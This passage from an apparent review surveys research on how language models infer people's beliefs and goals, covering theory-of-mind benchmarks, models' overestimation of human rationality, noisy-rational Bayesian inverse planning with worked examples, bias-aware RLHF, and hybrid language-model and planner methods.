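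In another reply, Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the models' errors on Ullman's altered stories to the physical scene. The model had not worked out that someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it. When Pi and colleagues spelled this out in the story, many of the errors disappeared. This is fairly good news for goal inference, because a fuller description of the scene can fix that kind of error. It would not help a model that didn't take people's beliefs into account.

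### What reasoning models changed

Most of these results predate *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested the reasoning models GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and also tested Claude with its thinking turned off. All of them passed the ordinary Sally-Anne test.

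Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. An answer got full marks if both it and its reasoning were correct, and half marks if it was a near miss or if the model corrected it when asked why. With thinking on, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions and zero on the other four. With thinking off, it averaged 0.7 on those ten.

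In one scenario, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Answering without reasoning first, Claude said Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys in himself. De Haan and colleagues see this as typical. They think the models could already find the right answer, and that training them to reason makes them find it more reliably without giving them a new ability.

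The four questions on which Claude scored zero come from two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves, and then Adu comes home and enters the room. The flower is in plain view on the suitcase, so the intended answer is that Adu will look there. No model got this right. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would go to the chest. The other story uses a transparent bag and an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned even half marks on it. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are easy only for a reader who can picture the room, which fits what Pi and colleagues found.

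The wording may also be to blame. The story adds that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which nudges any reader toward the chest, and the researchers report no human scores for comparison. In another story, a driver who can't read looks at a road sign, and the question is which way he will turn. GPT-5 scored zero on that question, but nothing in the story settles the answer. The test has only fourteen questions, so a few flawed ones affect the results a lot.

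De Haan and colleagues also reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, including some for a larger set of reworded Sally-Anne stories. The set has questions about characters with false beliefs and about characters with true ones. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| | False belief (% correct) | True belief (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
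| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 |

GPT-4o does badly when the character is wrong, as Ullman would have predicted. With more reasoning, o3-mini becomes nearly perfect on false beliefs but gets so much worse on true ones that its average stays at 64 percent. It seems to default to treating someone in the story as mistaken, which would also explain what Claude did with the flower. Extra reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since it helped o1 with true beliefs, but even at high effort o1 got fewer than half of those questions right.

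These scores make success on false-belief stories less impressive than it looks and weaken the claim that reasoning makes models more robust. An observer with this habit would also be a poor judge of goals. For example, when a woman goes to the right cupboard for the coffee, the observer would look for a mistake she hasn't made.

### Three cookies

The stories so far are short and mostly about where things are. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range, based on a booklet of illustrated stories that psychologists use with children. It has 591 stories with 1,976 questions and 844 pictures. The model answers in its own words as each story unfolds, and often gets feedback before the next part. A story counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. The text is enough for 399 of the stories, while the other 192 also require the pictures.

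The table shows the percentage of stories answered correctly in three categories. The first two columns cover stories that the models received as text alone.

| | Belief | Belief and desire together | Intention, pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight adult volunteers | 84 | 25 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 29 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98 | 57 | 27 |

The strongest models have nearly solved the belief stories. They do much worse on stories that combine a belief with a desire. In one of these, Leo tells his mother he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. The shop is noisy and she doesn't hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and tells him the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo opens the bag and looks surprised. He had assumed she heard him, so he took "the toy you asked for" to mean the robot.

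Most errors on stories like this come at the last question, where the model has to explain the surprise. The usual wrong answer is that Leo believed his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. The reader knows that she didn't know, but Leo doesn't.

When someone acts on a false belief, a model may explain the action by attributing a different goal to them. In an intention story from the original booklet, Marie's mother leaves a small cookie on the counter, a medium one on the table and a large one on a shelf. Marie asks her father to pack the big cookie for school. He can see only the small and medium ones from where he stands, so he packs the medium one, thinking it is the biggest. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the large cookie. When the researchers told them that he had packed the medium one and asked why, these models answered that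 the large one might be too big for a snack.

The models may make this error because they don't notice from the picture what the father can see. Without noticing that, a model has no reason to suspect a false belief, however well it understands such beliefs in general. The models' scores on belief stories, where the text describes who saw what, suggest that this is at least part of the problem.

The human scores are a weak benchmark. They come from eight unpaid volunteers, who each answered questions on 36 stories. Some overlooked details or gave answers too short to count, and one wasn't sure whether Leo's mother had bought anything. The combined category is also small. Its percentages are consistent with 21 stories, so Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 57 to 29 percent after the researchers added pictures means it got only about six fewer stories right. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro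 to grade the answers. When the three candidate graders disagreed about "why" questions in the text-based stories, Gemini agreed with human experts 82 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.4 and 29 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Searching an apartment

In all these stories, a narrator says who saw what and often who wants what. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that requires a model to infer more of this from behavior. The model gets a video, a written description, or both, of a person searching for an object in a simulated apartment. The description lists what the rooms and containers hold and what the person does. Each of the 600 test questions has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50 percent. Belief questions supply a goal and ask what the person thinks, while goal questions ask what she has been trying to get.

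*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about what a person believes. Mary is in an apartment with several dish bowls in the kitchen and two more in a living-room cabinet. She starts in the bedroom and walks toward the kitchen. The question is whether she thinks there is a dish bowl in the kitchen, assuming she has been trying to get one. She probably does, since she would otherwise have gone somewhere else.

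In this case, Mary is right about the kitchen. If someone had moved all the bowls there to the living room, the answer would be the same, because we would still infer what she expects to find from where she walks. A model that answers by checking what the kitchen contains would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The long list of objects is therefore a distraction in this question.

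A goal question is harder because the observer has to allow for different beliefs as well as different goals. In the notation of Bayesian inverse planning,

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief)

where Σ means adding up over all the beliefs the person might have. Take the woman at the empty cupboard, and suppose she wants either coffee or a plate, with equal probability. The observer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she expects coffee in that cupboard and a 5 percent chance that she expects plates there. She goes to a cupboard 90 percent of the time if she thinks it holds what she wants, and 10 percent of the time if she doesn't. Then the likelihood of her walk is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if she wants coffee, and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14 if she wants a plate. The probability that she wants coffee is 0.74 / 0.88, or 0.84. An observer who assumed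 that she knew the cupboard was empty would get 0.1 for both goals and learn nothing.

In the main example video in *MMToM-QA*, Emily walks past a wine glass she can see on a kitchen table, which is good evidence that she doesn't want it. At the end of the clip, she may be heading for some cabinets or for the microwave. According to the accompanying text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. If she is going to the microwave, a cupcake is a reasonable guess. If she is going to the cabinets, she may still want a cupcake and be wrong about where it is. A model that considers only objects actually in the cabinets would miss this possibility.

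The example needs both the video and the text, but many of the questions may not. In *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a later benchmark with several people in each scene, Shi, Ye and colleagues object that the earlier benchmark's video and text each cover every aspect of the activity and the surroundings, which makes it hard to tell what a model learned from each. The overlap is useful for studying goal inference, because researchers can test models on the text alone and exclude errors of vision.

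### Worse than a coin flip

Jin and colleagues separate goal questions by the state of the person's belief. The table compares people with GPT-4, an old OpenAI model from March 2023.

| What the person believes | People (% correct) | GPT-4 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 85.8 | 48.0 |
| False belief | 76.7 | 42.7 |
| Updated belief | 65.0 | 2.7 |

GPT-4 is no better than chance at inferring a person's goal even when the person's belief is true, so false beliefs can't be the main reason for its poor scores. False beliefs lower GPT-4's score by five points and people's scores by nine.

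In an updated-belief question, the person learns something during the search, and the model has to take that into account when inferring her goal. Suppose Emily goes to the microwave, which is evidence that she wants what is in it. She then opens it, sees the cupcake, shuts the door and walks away. If she had wanted the cupcake, she would almost certainly have taken it, so she must be looking for something else.

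A model that guessed at random on questions with two options would score about 50 percent, so ignorance can't explain GPT-4's score of 2.7 percent. Reversing its answers would give a score of 97.3 percent, far above the human score. To get almost every question wrong, a model has to respond consistently to some feature of the scene that points to the wrong answer.

The errors most likely come from a rule that a person wants whatever is in the place she last went to. In the microwave example, this rule picks the cupcake. It would work reasonably well for someone who is still on her way to a container, but fail nearly every time for someone who has looked inside and moved on. The landmark method would make the same mistake because it doesn't account for backtracking.

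GPT-4o showed a similar weakness in a task by Gelpí and colleagues, in which a walker finds a restaurant closed and turns back to another. When prompted directly, it gave the correct order of preferences a probability of 1.2 percent, compared with the 5 percent it would have given by treating all 20 candidates as equally likely.

People scored only 65 percent on the questions about updated beliefs, so these questions are hard, and some may be ambiguous. But people still scored above chance, while GPT-4 did not.

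### GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3

Zhang and colleagues ran newer models on all 600 questions after turning the video and text into a single written description. They report one score for belief and goal questions together.

| | Without thinking (%) | With thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 45.0 |

Each Gemini 3 model has only one reported score, with no indication of how much it reasoned: 67.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 60.8 percent for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Thinking raises GPT-5.2's score by 8.5 points but barely changes those of the two Qwen models. The questions are within reach, since GPT-5.2 gets 76.5 percent as part of a hybrid method and a model with only three billion parameters gets 77.8 percent after training for the task.

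The combined score does not show how well GPT-5.2 with thinking infers goals, which matters most here. If half of the questions are about goals and the model gets 97 percent of the belief questions right, as o3-mini did in the tests by Kim and colleagues, then it gets only 50 percent of the goal questions right. If it gets 80 percent of the belief questions right, it gets 67 percent of the goal questions right. A goal score of 50 percent would mean little progress on goals since GPT-4, while 67 percent would mean a good deal. Separate results for updated beliefs would be even more informative than a separate score for goals. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest models in *CoMMET*.

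### Tracking a belief and using it

Models may do badly on goal questions either because they fail to keep track of what the person believes, or because they keep track of it well enough but fail to use it when they interpret the person's actions.

Kim and colleagues scored the two kinds of question separately, as de Haan and colleagues report. They used only the text of *MMToM-QA*. Because some of the original arrangements violated common sense, they replaced the names of objects and places with letters, so a model couldn't rely on knowing where people usually keep things such as cupcakes.

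| | Belief questions (%) | Goal questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5 | 24.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| o1, high effort | 95.1 | 59.2 |

Extra reasoning adds 25 points to o3-mini's score on beliefs but only 7 to its score on goals. In the full list, only o1 and o1-preview get more than half of the goal questions right. DeepSeek R1 gets 24.5 percent right, which is so far below chance that it, too, must be following some misleading rule. If losing track of beliefs were the whole problem, a model that answers 97 percent of belief questions correctly should do much better than this on goals.

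The gap between belief and goal scores overstates how much better models are at inferring beliefs, though. A belief question states the goal, so a model can often answer it by assuming that the person thinks the object is where she is going. That rule gives the right answer about Mary and the dish bowl without any record of what Mary has seen. A high score therefore shows that a model can keep Mary's beliefs apart from the true contents of the kitchen, which GPT-3.5 couldn't reliably do in comparable stories, but not that it could follow her beliefs through a long search. The goal question also has two unknowns, while the belief question has one, so we should expect any observer to score somewhat lower on the goal question.

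A direct test would be to tell the model what the person believes at each step and then ask for her goal. If the score rose to the human level, the model's trouble was in tracking her beliefs, and if it barely moved, the trouble was in using them to infer her goal. Pi and colleagues did something similar for physical scenes when they spelled out that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag.

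One type of story in *CoMMET* comes close to this test. A child is looking for something that is in one of two places, and the model guesses which. The researchers then tell the model that the child believes the thing is in the other place, and it predicts where she will look. She looks there and doesn't find it, and the last question is where the thing really is. The model is told what the child believes, so it doesn't have to track anything, and only one place is left. Chen and colleagues found that models often got this last question wrong, naming some third place or answering that the location was unknown. The question is about an object and not a goal, but the models missed the same step GPT-4 needed for updated beliefs, which is drawing a conclusion from a failed search. On present evidence, recent reasoning models' errors on goal questions come more from failing to use beliefs than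 from failing to track them. Both failures are common in older models and on tasks that depend on pictures.

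## What does it conclude when people act irrationally or make mistakes?

A false belief can make sensible behavior look odd, but people also act against their own aims even when they know all the relevant facts. Someone who knows where the café is may make a random slip and turn the wrong way because she is thinking about something else. She may walk to a locked storeroom without the key because she planned only as far as the door. She may buy a lottery ticket every week because she overestimates long shots. This last error is a systematic bias that goes the same way every time, so watching her for longer doesn't average it out. She may also pace while talking on the phone, with no destination.

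Under the noisy-rational rule, better actions are more likely but not certain. The rule handles slips well, but it can account for planning failures, biases and pacing only by lowering β, which treats them all as randomness.

The observer's conclusion depends heavily on how far β is lowered. In the corridor between the café and the library, the man's two steps toward the café put the probability that he was going there at 0.98 with β = 1. With β = 0.1, the same two steps put it at only 0.60, and even walking all the way to the café door raises it to only 0.73. The observer can't tell from two steps which value of β is right.

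A language model has no explicit rationality parameter (β), but researchers can find out how rational it assumes people are by asking it to predict and interpret people's choices.

### Gambles and candies

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, did both with five models from 2024. For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10. Their standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

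The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. In each pair, the first figure is for direct answers and the second is for answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

| | With people's choices | With higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.93 |
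| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would nearly always take the better bet, but they don't. For example, people tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and avoid them when a gain is likely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

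However, reasoning raised every model's correlation with people's choices, because the direct answers were poor in another way. GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities properly and ignoring them.

The way the question was asked may also explain a little of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48. A model asked what one participant would choose will be right most often if it always names the majority's choice, even when the majority is only 60 percent, so its answers look more consistent than people's choices are. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble, and the correlations with expected value fell only slightly.

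The second half of the study uses an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Volunteers saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of candies, and ranked them by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Taking one orange candy over a red and a green one together is strong evidence that the person likes orange, while taking an orange candy when nothing else is on offer is weak evidence. In another version the items were electric shocks, where choosing one shock over two others is weak evidence of which shock the person minds least.

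People's rankings of the candy choices correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian model that assumes the chooser follows the noisy-rational rule. Liu and colleagues gave the language models the same choices in pairs and built a ranking from the answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. Without that reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.51.

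Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are rational, both when predicting their choices and when interpreting them, and that people make the same assumption about one another. They suggest that training text may be partly responsible, because editing removes mistakes from books and articles.

### Twenty coffees or seven

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's rankings with those of human observers and formal models, not with what the chooser actually liked. The correlation of 0.97 with human observers therefore doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o inferred the chooser's preferences. If people and GPT-4o make the same mistake about the chooser, the correlation goes up.

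Suppose a man turns down a free coffee for a 5 percent chance of a concert ticket. An observer who assumes he weighs the odds correctly will infer that the ticket is worth at least 20 coffees to him. But many people overrate small chances. If he treats 5 percent as if it were 15 percent, the ticket only needs to be worth about seven coffees to him. Two observers who assume he is rational will agree on 20, even though that may be three times too high. An assistant that acts on their inference might spend far too much of his money on concerts.

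The candy choices are also a weak test of how a model interprets mistakes. A strong taste for orange is enough to explain an odd-looking choice, such as one orange candy over two others, and the task gives no reason to suppose anything else. An observer therefore seldom has to decide whether the chooser made a mistake.

Liu and colleagues had no human predictions about the gambles to compare with the models'. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were. People therefore err in the same direction as the models, but it is unknown whether they err as much. Liu and colleagues propose training some models to match what people expect of each other and others to match what people do. A model that infers goals needs the second kind of training, even if users find its conclusions less natural.

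*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) also challenges the claim that the models use one consistent picture of human decisions. It tested GPT-4o on predicting actions from mental states and inferring mental states from actions. If GPT-4o used one consistent picture, applying Bayes' rule to its predictions should reproduce its inferences, but the two didn't match. GPT-4o also fell short on an easier check, which required only that at least one mental state it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had seen. These tasks were different from the gambles and candies, so the results don't overturn the correlations, but they do suggest that teaching a model to predict human errors wouldn't automatically improve its judgment of what people want.

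### Playing too smart

The models Liu and colleagues tested are old, and most of the newer evidence comes from games in which players have to anticipate one another.

In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If everyone realizes this, the best choice is 22, and perfectly rational players who expect each other to be perfectly rational all end up at 0. Real players stop after a step or two. If their average is 30, the target is 20, and anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 loses.

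Economists led by Dmitry Dagaev had language models play this game and published the results in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models overestimated how logically people would play, whether the opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The five models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Audacy's *Study indicates AI thinks humans are smarter than we actually are*, so the overestimation isn't limited to models from early 2024.

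Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested something closer to goal inference. In their Social Prediction Game, the observer watches a player make a series of choices and predicts the next one. Each player has a stable motive, such as greed or risk aversion. The best models predicted almost as accurately as people. But people improved by working out the player's motive, while the models did not become more accurate in later rounds. The models also failed to use what they had seen of a player when that player appeared in a second game.

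An observer can learn how rational someone is only by watching them repeatedly. One odd choice could be a slip, a strange taste or a bias, but after ten choices the observer can begin to tell which. A model that doesn't learn from a person's past choices has to rely on general assumptions about people. Those may be accurate enough for the average person, but they will be wrong about anyone unusual.

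Results from the second game, the inspection game, are more mixed. In its usual form, an employer decides whether to check on a worker, and the worker decides whether to work or slack off. Each tries to guess what the other will do. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-5's winnings and people's. When prompted to think about the opponent first, GPT-4.1 predicted the opponent's choices better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse than chance. All three earned more with this prompt than without it, so winnings are a poor guide to how well a model predicts its opponent.

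A model's humanlike choices can be misleading in the same way. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff for which people will pay only a small amount. Models can also answer cautiously, but Huang and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models decide as people do. A model that gives a low price for different reasons may not be able to identify a person's reasons for doing so.

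None of these studies repeats the gamble or candy experiments with a newer model. The tendency to overrate people's rationality clearly persisted in models after GPT-4o, but its strength in GPT-5 or its successors is still unknown.

### A detour around nothing

When an observer can't find a goal that the behavior serves efficiently, it may be right to expect nothing in particular. Even infants, who normally expect a shape to move efficiently, seem to form no expectation about what it will do next if it makes needless detours from the start.

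*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic et al., 2021) turns findings like this into a test for machines. In its irrational-agent task, the observer sees eight short animations of a shape moving to an object. In one version, the shape curves around a barrier each time. In the other, a different shape follows the same curved paths with no barrier. In the final animation, the shape takes an inefficient path to its goal. This should be more surprising from the shape that had always been efficient, and the observer passes if it rates it that way. Guessing scores 50 percent.

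The table compares this task with an easier one, in which the barrier is gone and the efficient shape either goes straight to the object or repeats its old curve. The first three rows show neural networks that Gandhi and colleagues trained on thousands of similar animations. The last row shows a Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

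| | Efficient shape repeats its old curve (%) | Irrational-agent task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action-predicting network, simple | 94.0 | 73.8 |
| Action-predicting network, recurrent | 92.8 | 56.5 |
| Video-predicting network | 99.2 | 50.1 |
| Bayesian model | 94.9 | 96.6 |

The networks learned that shapes move efficiently, but most of them still predicted efficient movement from a shape that had never moved that way. The video network did best of the four on the easier task but performed at chance on the harder one.

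None of these is a vision-language model. Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* found that a video transformer, a more recent type of network, matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, but it isn't a vision-language model either. The nearest evidence about vision-language models comes from other tests of intuitive psychology. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) found that the models of that time were worse than people at judging others' preferences, but this result is too old and too indirect to show how a current model would do here.

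The Bayesian model succeeds because it estimates β for each agent instead of fixing it in advance. It starts with a range of possible values and updates their probabilities, along with its estimate of what the agent likes, over all eight animations. In the corridor, suppose an observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. If the man walks five steps straight to the café, the probability that β is 1 rises to 0.89, and the probability that he is going to the café is 0.97, compared with 0.73 when β was fixed at 0.1. If he goes left, right, left and right again, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 0.85 and the two destinations remain equally likely. Since he is probably erratic, his next step will be weak evidence of where he is going.

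Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the rules of the animated world by hand and gave the model the exact position of every object, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of networks that had to learn from examples. Low β, which makes actions more random, also describes the irrational shape poorly. The shape makes neat curves around walls that aren't there, whereas a random path would be different every time. A person who moved like that might have a habit, or be avoiding a wet floor the observer can't see. The task tests only whether the observer stops expecting efficiency, so a model can pass without accounting for either explanation.

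### Planning as far as the door

Planning failures have more structure than random noise, and a model that includes this structure can infer a good deal from them. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed such a model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Its agent searches ahead with a limited and partly random amount of effort, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again from wherever it ends up.

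A woman knows that the storeroom is four steps to her left and that its key is in a drawer to her right, on the way to the garden. An observer initially thinks she is equally likely to want the storeroom or the garden. She walks left to the storeroom, stops at the locked door and turns back.

A perfect planner would go right first under either goal, to fetch the key for the storeroom or to reach the garden. The noisy-rational rule therefore treats each of her four steps to the left as a mistake under both goals. At β = 1, each of these steps has a probability of 0.12 under either goal, so the odds stay even. Her walk back is also expected under both goals, so it doesn't help distinguish them. An observer who relies only on her latest move will conclude that she is going to the garden.

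Now suppose that half of all people who want the storeroom plan only the route to its door. For them, each step left has a probability of 0.88. Averaged over good and poor planners, the walk has a probability of 0.30 if she wants the storeroom:

(0.88⁴ + 0.12⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.30

If she wants the garden, the probability is 0.12⁴, or about 0.0002. The odds in favor of the storeroom are about 1,500 to 1, and they do not change when she turns around. The observer can also see what went wrong and could offer to bring her the key.

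The 2020 program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current partial plan. It drops the guesses that fit the latest actions badly and extends a guessed plan only when the agent has used it up, so it doesn't have to compute a full plan for every goal at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported that it inferred goals better than an inverse reinforcement learning method did, including when the agent failed or backtracked.

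The method still needs someone to write down the rules of the world and a list of goals. It also treats errors as failures to look far enough ahead. A man who overrates a 5 percent chance is making a different kind of error, and more search wouldn't make him choose the coffee.

### Discounting a biased answer

Biases like his raise a practical problem in training language models, because developers use people's choices between pairs of answers as evidence of what people want. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually assumes the noisy-rational rule with a single β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let β vary instead. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias affected the choice, and then

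β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 20 percent likely to be biased gets a β of 0.95. One that is 80 percent likely to be biased gets 0.05, so the program learns almost nothing from it.

Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way prefer biased answers less often, even when most of the training choices are biased. But they simulated the biased choices by taking questions with known correct answers, such as probability puzzles, and labeling the biased answer as the preferred one, by default three times in four. Personal tastes, such as a preference for one candy over another, have no known correct answers. For one of the two datasets, they also had to correct the language model that looked for bias, using 20 labeled examples of each type, because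 it sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards.

Lowering β also discards information. An observer who suspects that the man with the concert ticket is biased, and so sets β near zero, learns almost nothing from the man's choice. An observer who knows how much the man overrates small chances can still infer that the ticket is worth at least seven coffees to him. Horter and colleagues cite 2021 work by Chan and colleagues in which explicitly modeling structured irrationality improved inferences about what people want.

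Separating mistakes from preferences requires estimating both together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for choices in games about shared resources. Its model uses one set of numbers for how much a player cares about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and another for how the player decides, including how heavily it discounts the future, how often it looks only one round ahead, and how often it repeats its last move. A player who takes too much from a common pool may be selfish or may not have thought about the next round, and a model that leaves out short-sightedness will classify the player as selfish in either case.

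The joint model predicted new choices better than a model that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. This is encouraging because preferences should carry over between games even when the decisions differ. But the players were language models, so the study doesn't show that the same fitted values apply to people.

### Someone who doesn't know yet

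Some people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. A new subscriber to a film service may try comedies, horror and documentaries before settling on thrillers, and an observer who assumes each early choice reflects a settled preference will recommend the wrong films.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can and can't learn in such cases. They first assume only that the subscriber is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the subscriber's average loss from not always picking the best film shrinks toward zero. The observer can then simply recommend whatever the subscriber chose last. The total loss from these recommendations is at most the subscriber's own total loss plus 1, on a scale where the best and worst films differ by 1.

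But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn more than which option is best. For any method the observer uses, there is some no-regret learner for whom its errors about the other options never shrink to zero. For example, if a subscriber ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues can infer more by assuming that the subscriber follows the noisy-rational rule and estimates the value of each option more accurately over time. Such a subscriber keeps choosing comedies occasionally, and how often they do so shows how much they like them. If they settle into watching thrillers 70 percent of the time, comedies 20 percent and horror 10 percent, then at β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(70/20), or 1.25, units more to them than comedies, and comedies are worth 0.69 units more than horror.

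The calculation requires a value for β. At β = 0.5, the same viewing record gives differences of 2.5 and 1.4. The subscriber may have mild tastes and follow them closely, or strong tastes and follow them carelessly, and more viewing data of this kind cannot distinguish the two.

### Does he hate the café?

Under the noisy-rational rule, behavior alone can't show whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it, let alone how strongly. The rule depends only on the rationality parameter β multiplied by value, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, a man who wants to reach the café and is good at getting what he wants will walk left down the corridor, and so will a man who wants to avoid the café and is reliably bad at getting what he wants.

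*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives a general argument that behavior alone can't reveal a person's preferences. It treats behavior as the product of preferences and a decision procedure that turns them into actions. The observer sees only the behavior. Any behavior fits a perfectly rational person whose one desire is to do exactly what they did. It also fits someone with no preferences whose procedure happens to produce those actions, and someone with the opposite preferences who always does the worst thing available by those preferences. More observation can't decide between these explanations, because all three predict the same actions in every situation.

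Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives a description. Any full account of someone's preferences and decision procedure can be run to produce their behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The absurd accounts are only a few lines longer than that minimum, because they need just the program for the behavior and a short addition, such as "and this is all they want". The true account is probably longer, because it has to separate a person's tastes from their many biases. A preference for simplicity will therefore tend to favor an absurd account over the true one.

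Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can infer preferences only by adding assumptions that the behavior itself doesn't supply. The reply to them is that fairly modest assumptions are mostly enough. If we assume that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, we can conclude that the man doesn't hate the café. If we assume that his habits of mind stay the same from day to day, an observer can measure them when his goal is known. Suppose someone pays him to go to the library several times and he takes 12 wrong steps in every 100. That error rate corresponds to β = 1, and the observer can use this value on a day when nobody knows where he is going. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored both kinds of assumption in 2019. They tried to learn people's biases either by assuming that people are close to optimal or by using some tasks where people's preferences were already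 known.

These assumptions rule out absurd explanations but leave some ordinary ones. A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate her chances, or she may enjoy imagining what she would do with the money. Under either explanation, she is consistent from week to week and better than chance at getting what she wants. Telling her the true odds would help distinguish the two. If she then stops, she had probably misjudged the odds. If she continues, she may enjoy the game or may not have absorbed the odds, and the observer would have to decide how much to trust her own account of why she plays.

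## What is gained when the language model describes the situation and a planner does the inference?

An inverse planner is good at calculating how likely each goal is, but someone first has to describe the situation to it. Language models can take in an ordinary description of a kitchen or a game, but they often misjudge what a person's actions reveal about the person's goal. A *hybrid method* divides the work between the two. In the most direct kind, the language model turns words or pictures into a formal description of the situation, and the system then uses a planner and Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal.

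### The red key

NIPE, which Ying and colleagues presented in 2023, infers goals from short stories about a game show. Alice has to reach one of three trophies, and locked doors block the way to some of them. In one story, the gold trophy is behind a green door, the silver behind a yellow door and a red door, and the bronze behind a red door. A key opens any door of a different color. Alice picks up a red key.

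GPT-3.5 translates such stories into code piece by piece. The code for this one lists the three goals, the locks in front of each, and the keys (green, yellow and red). The sentence about Alice becomes a condition that her actions must meet:

`(exists (?k - key) (and (has Alice ?k) (iscolor ?k red)))`

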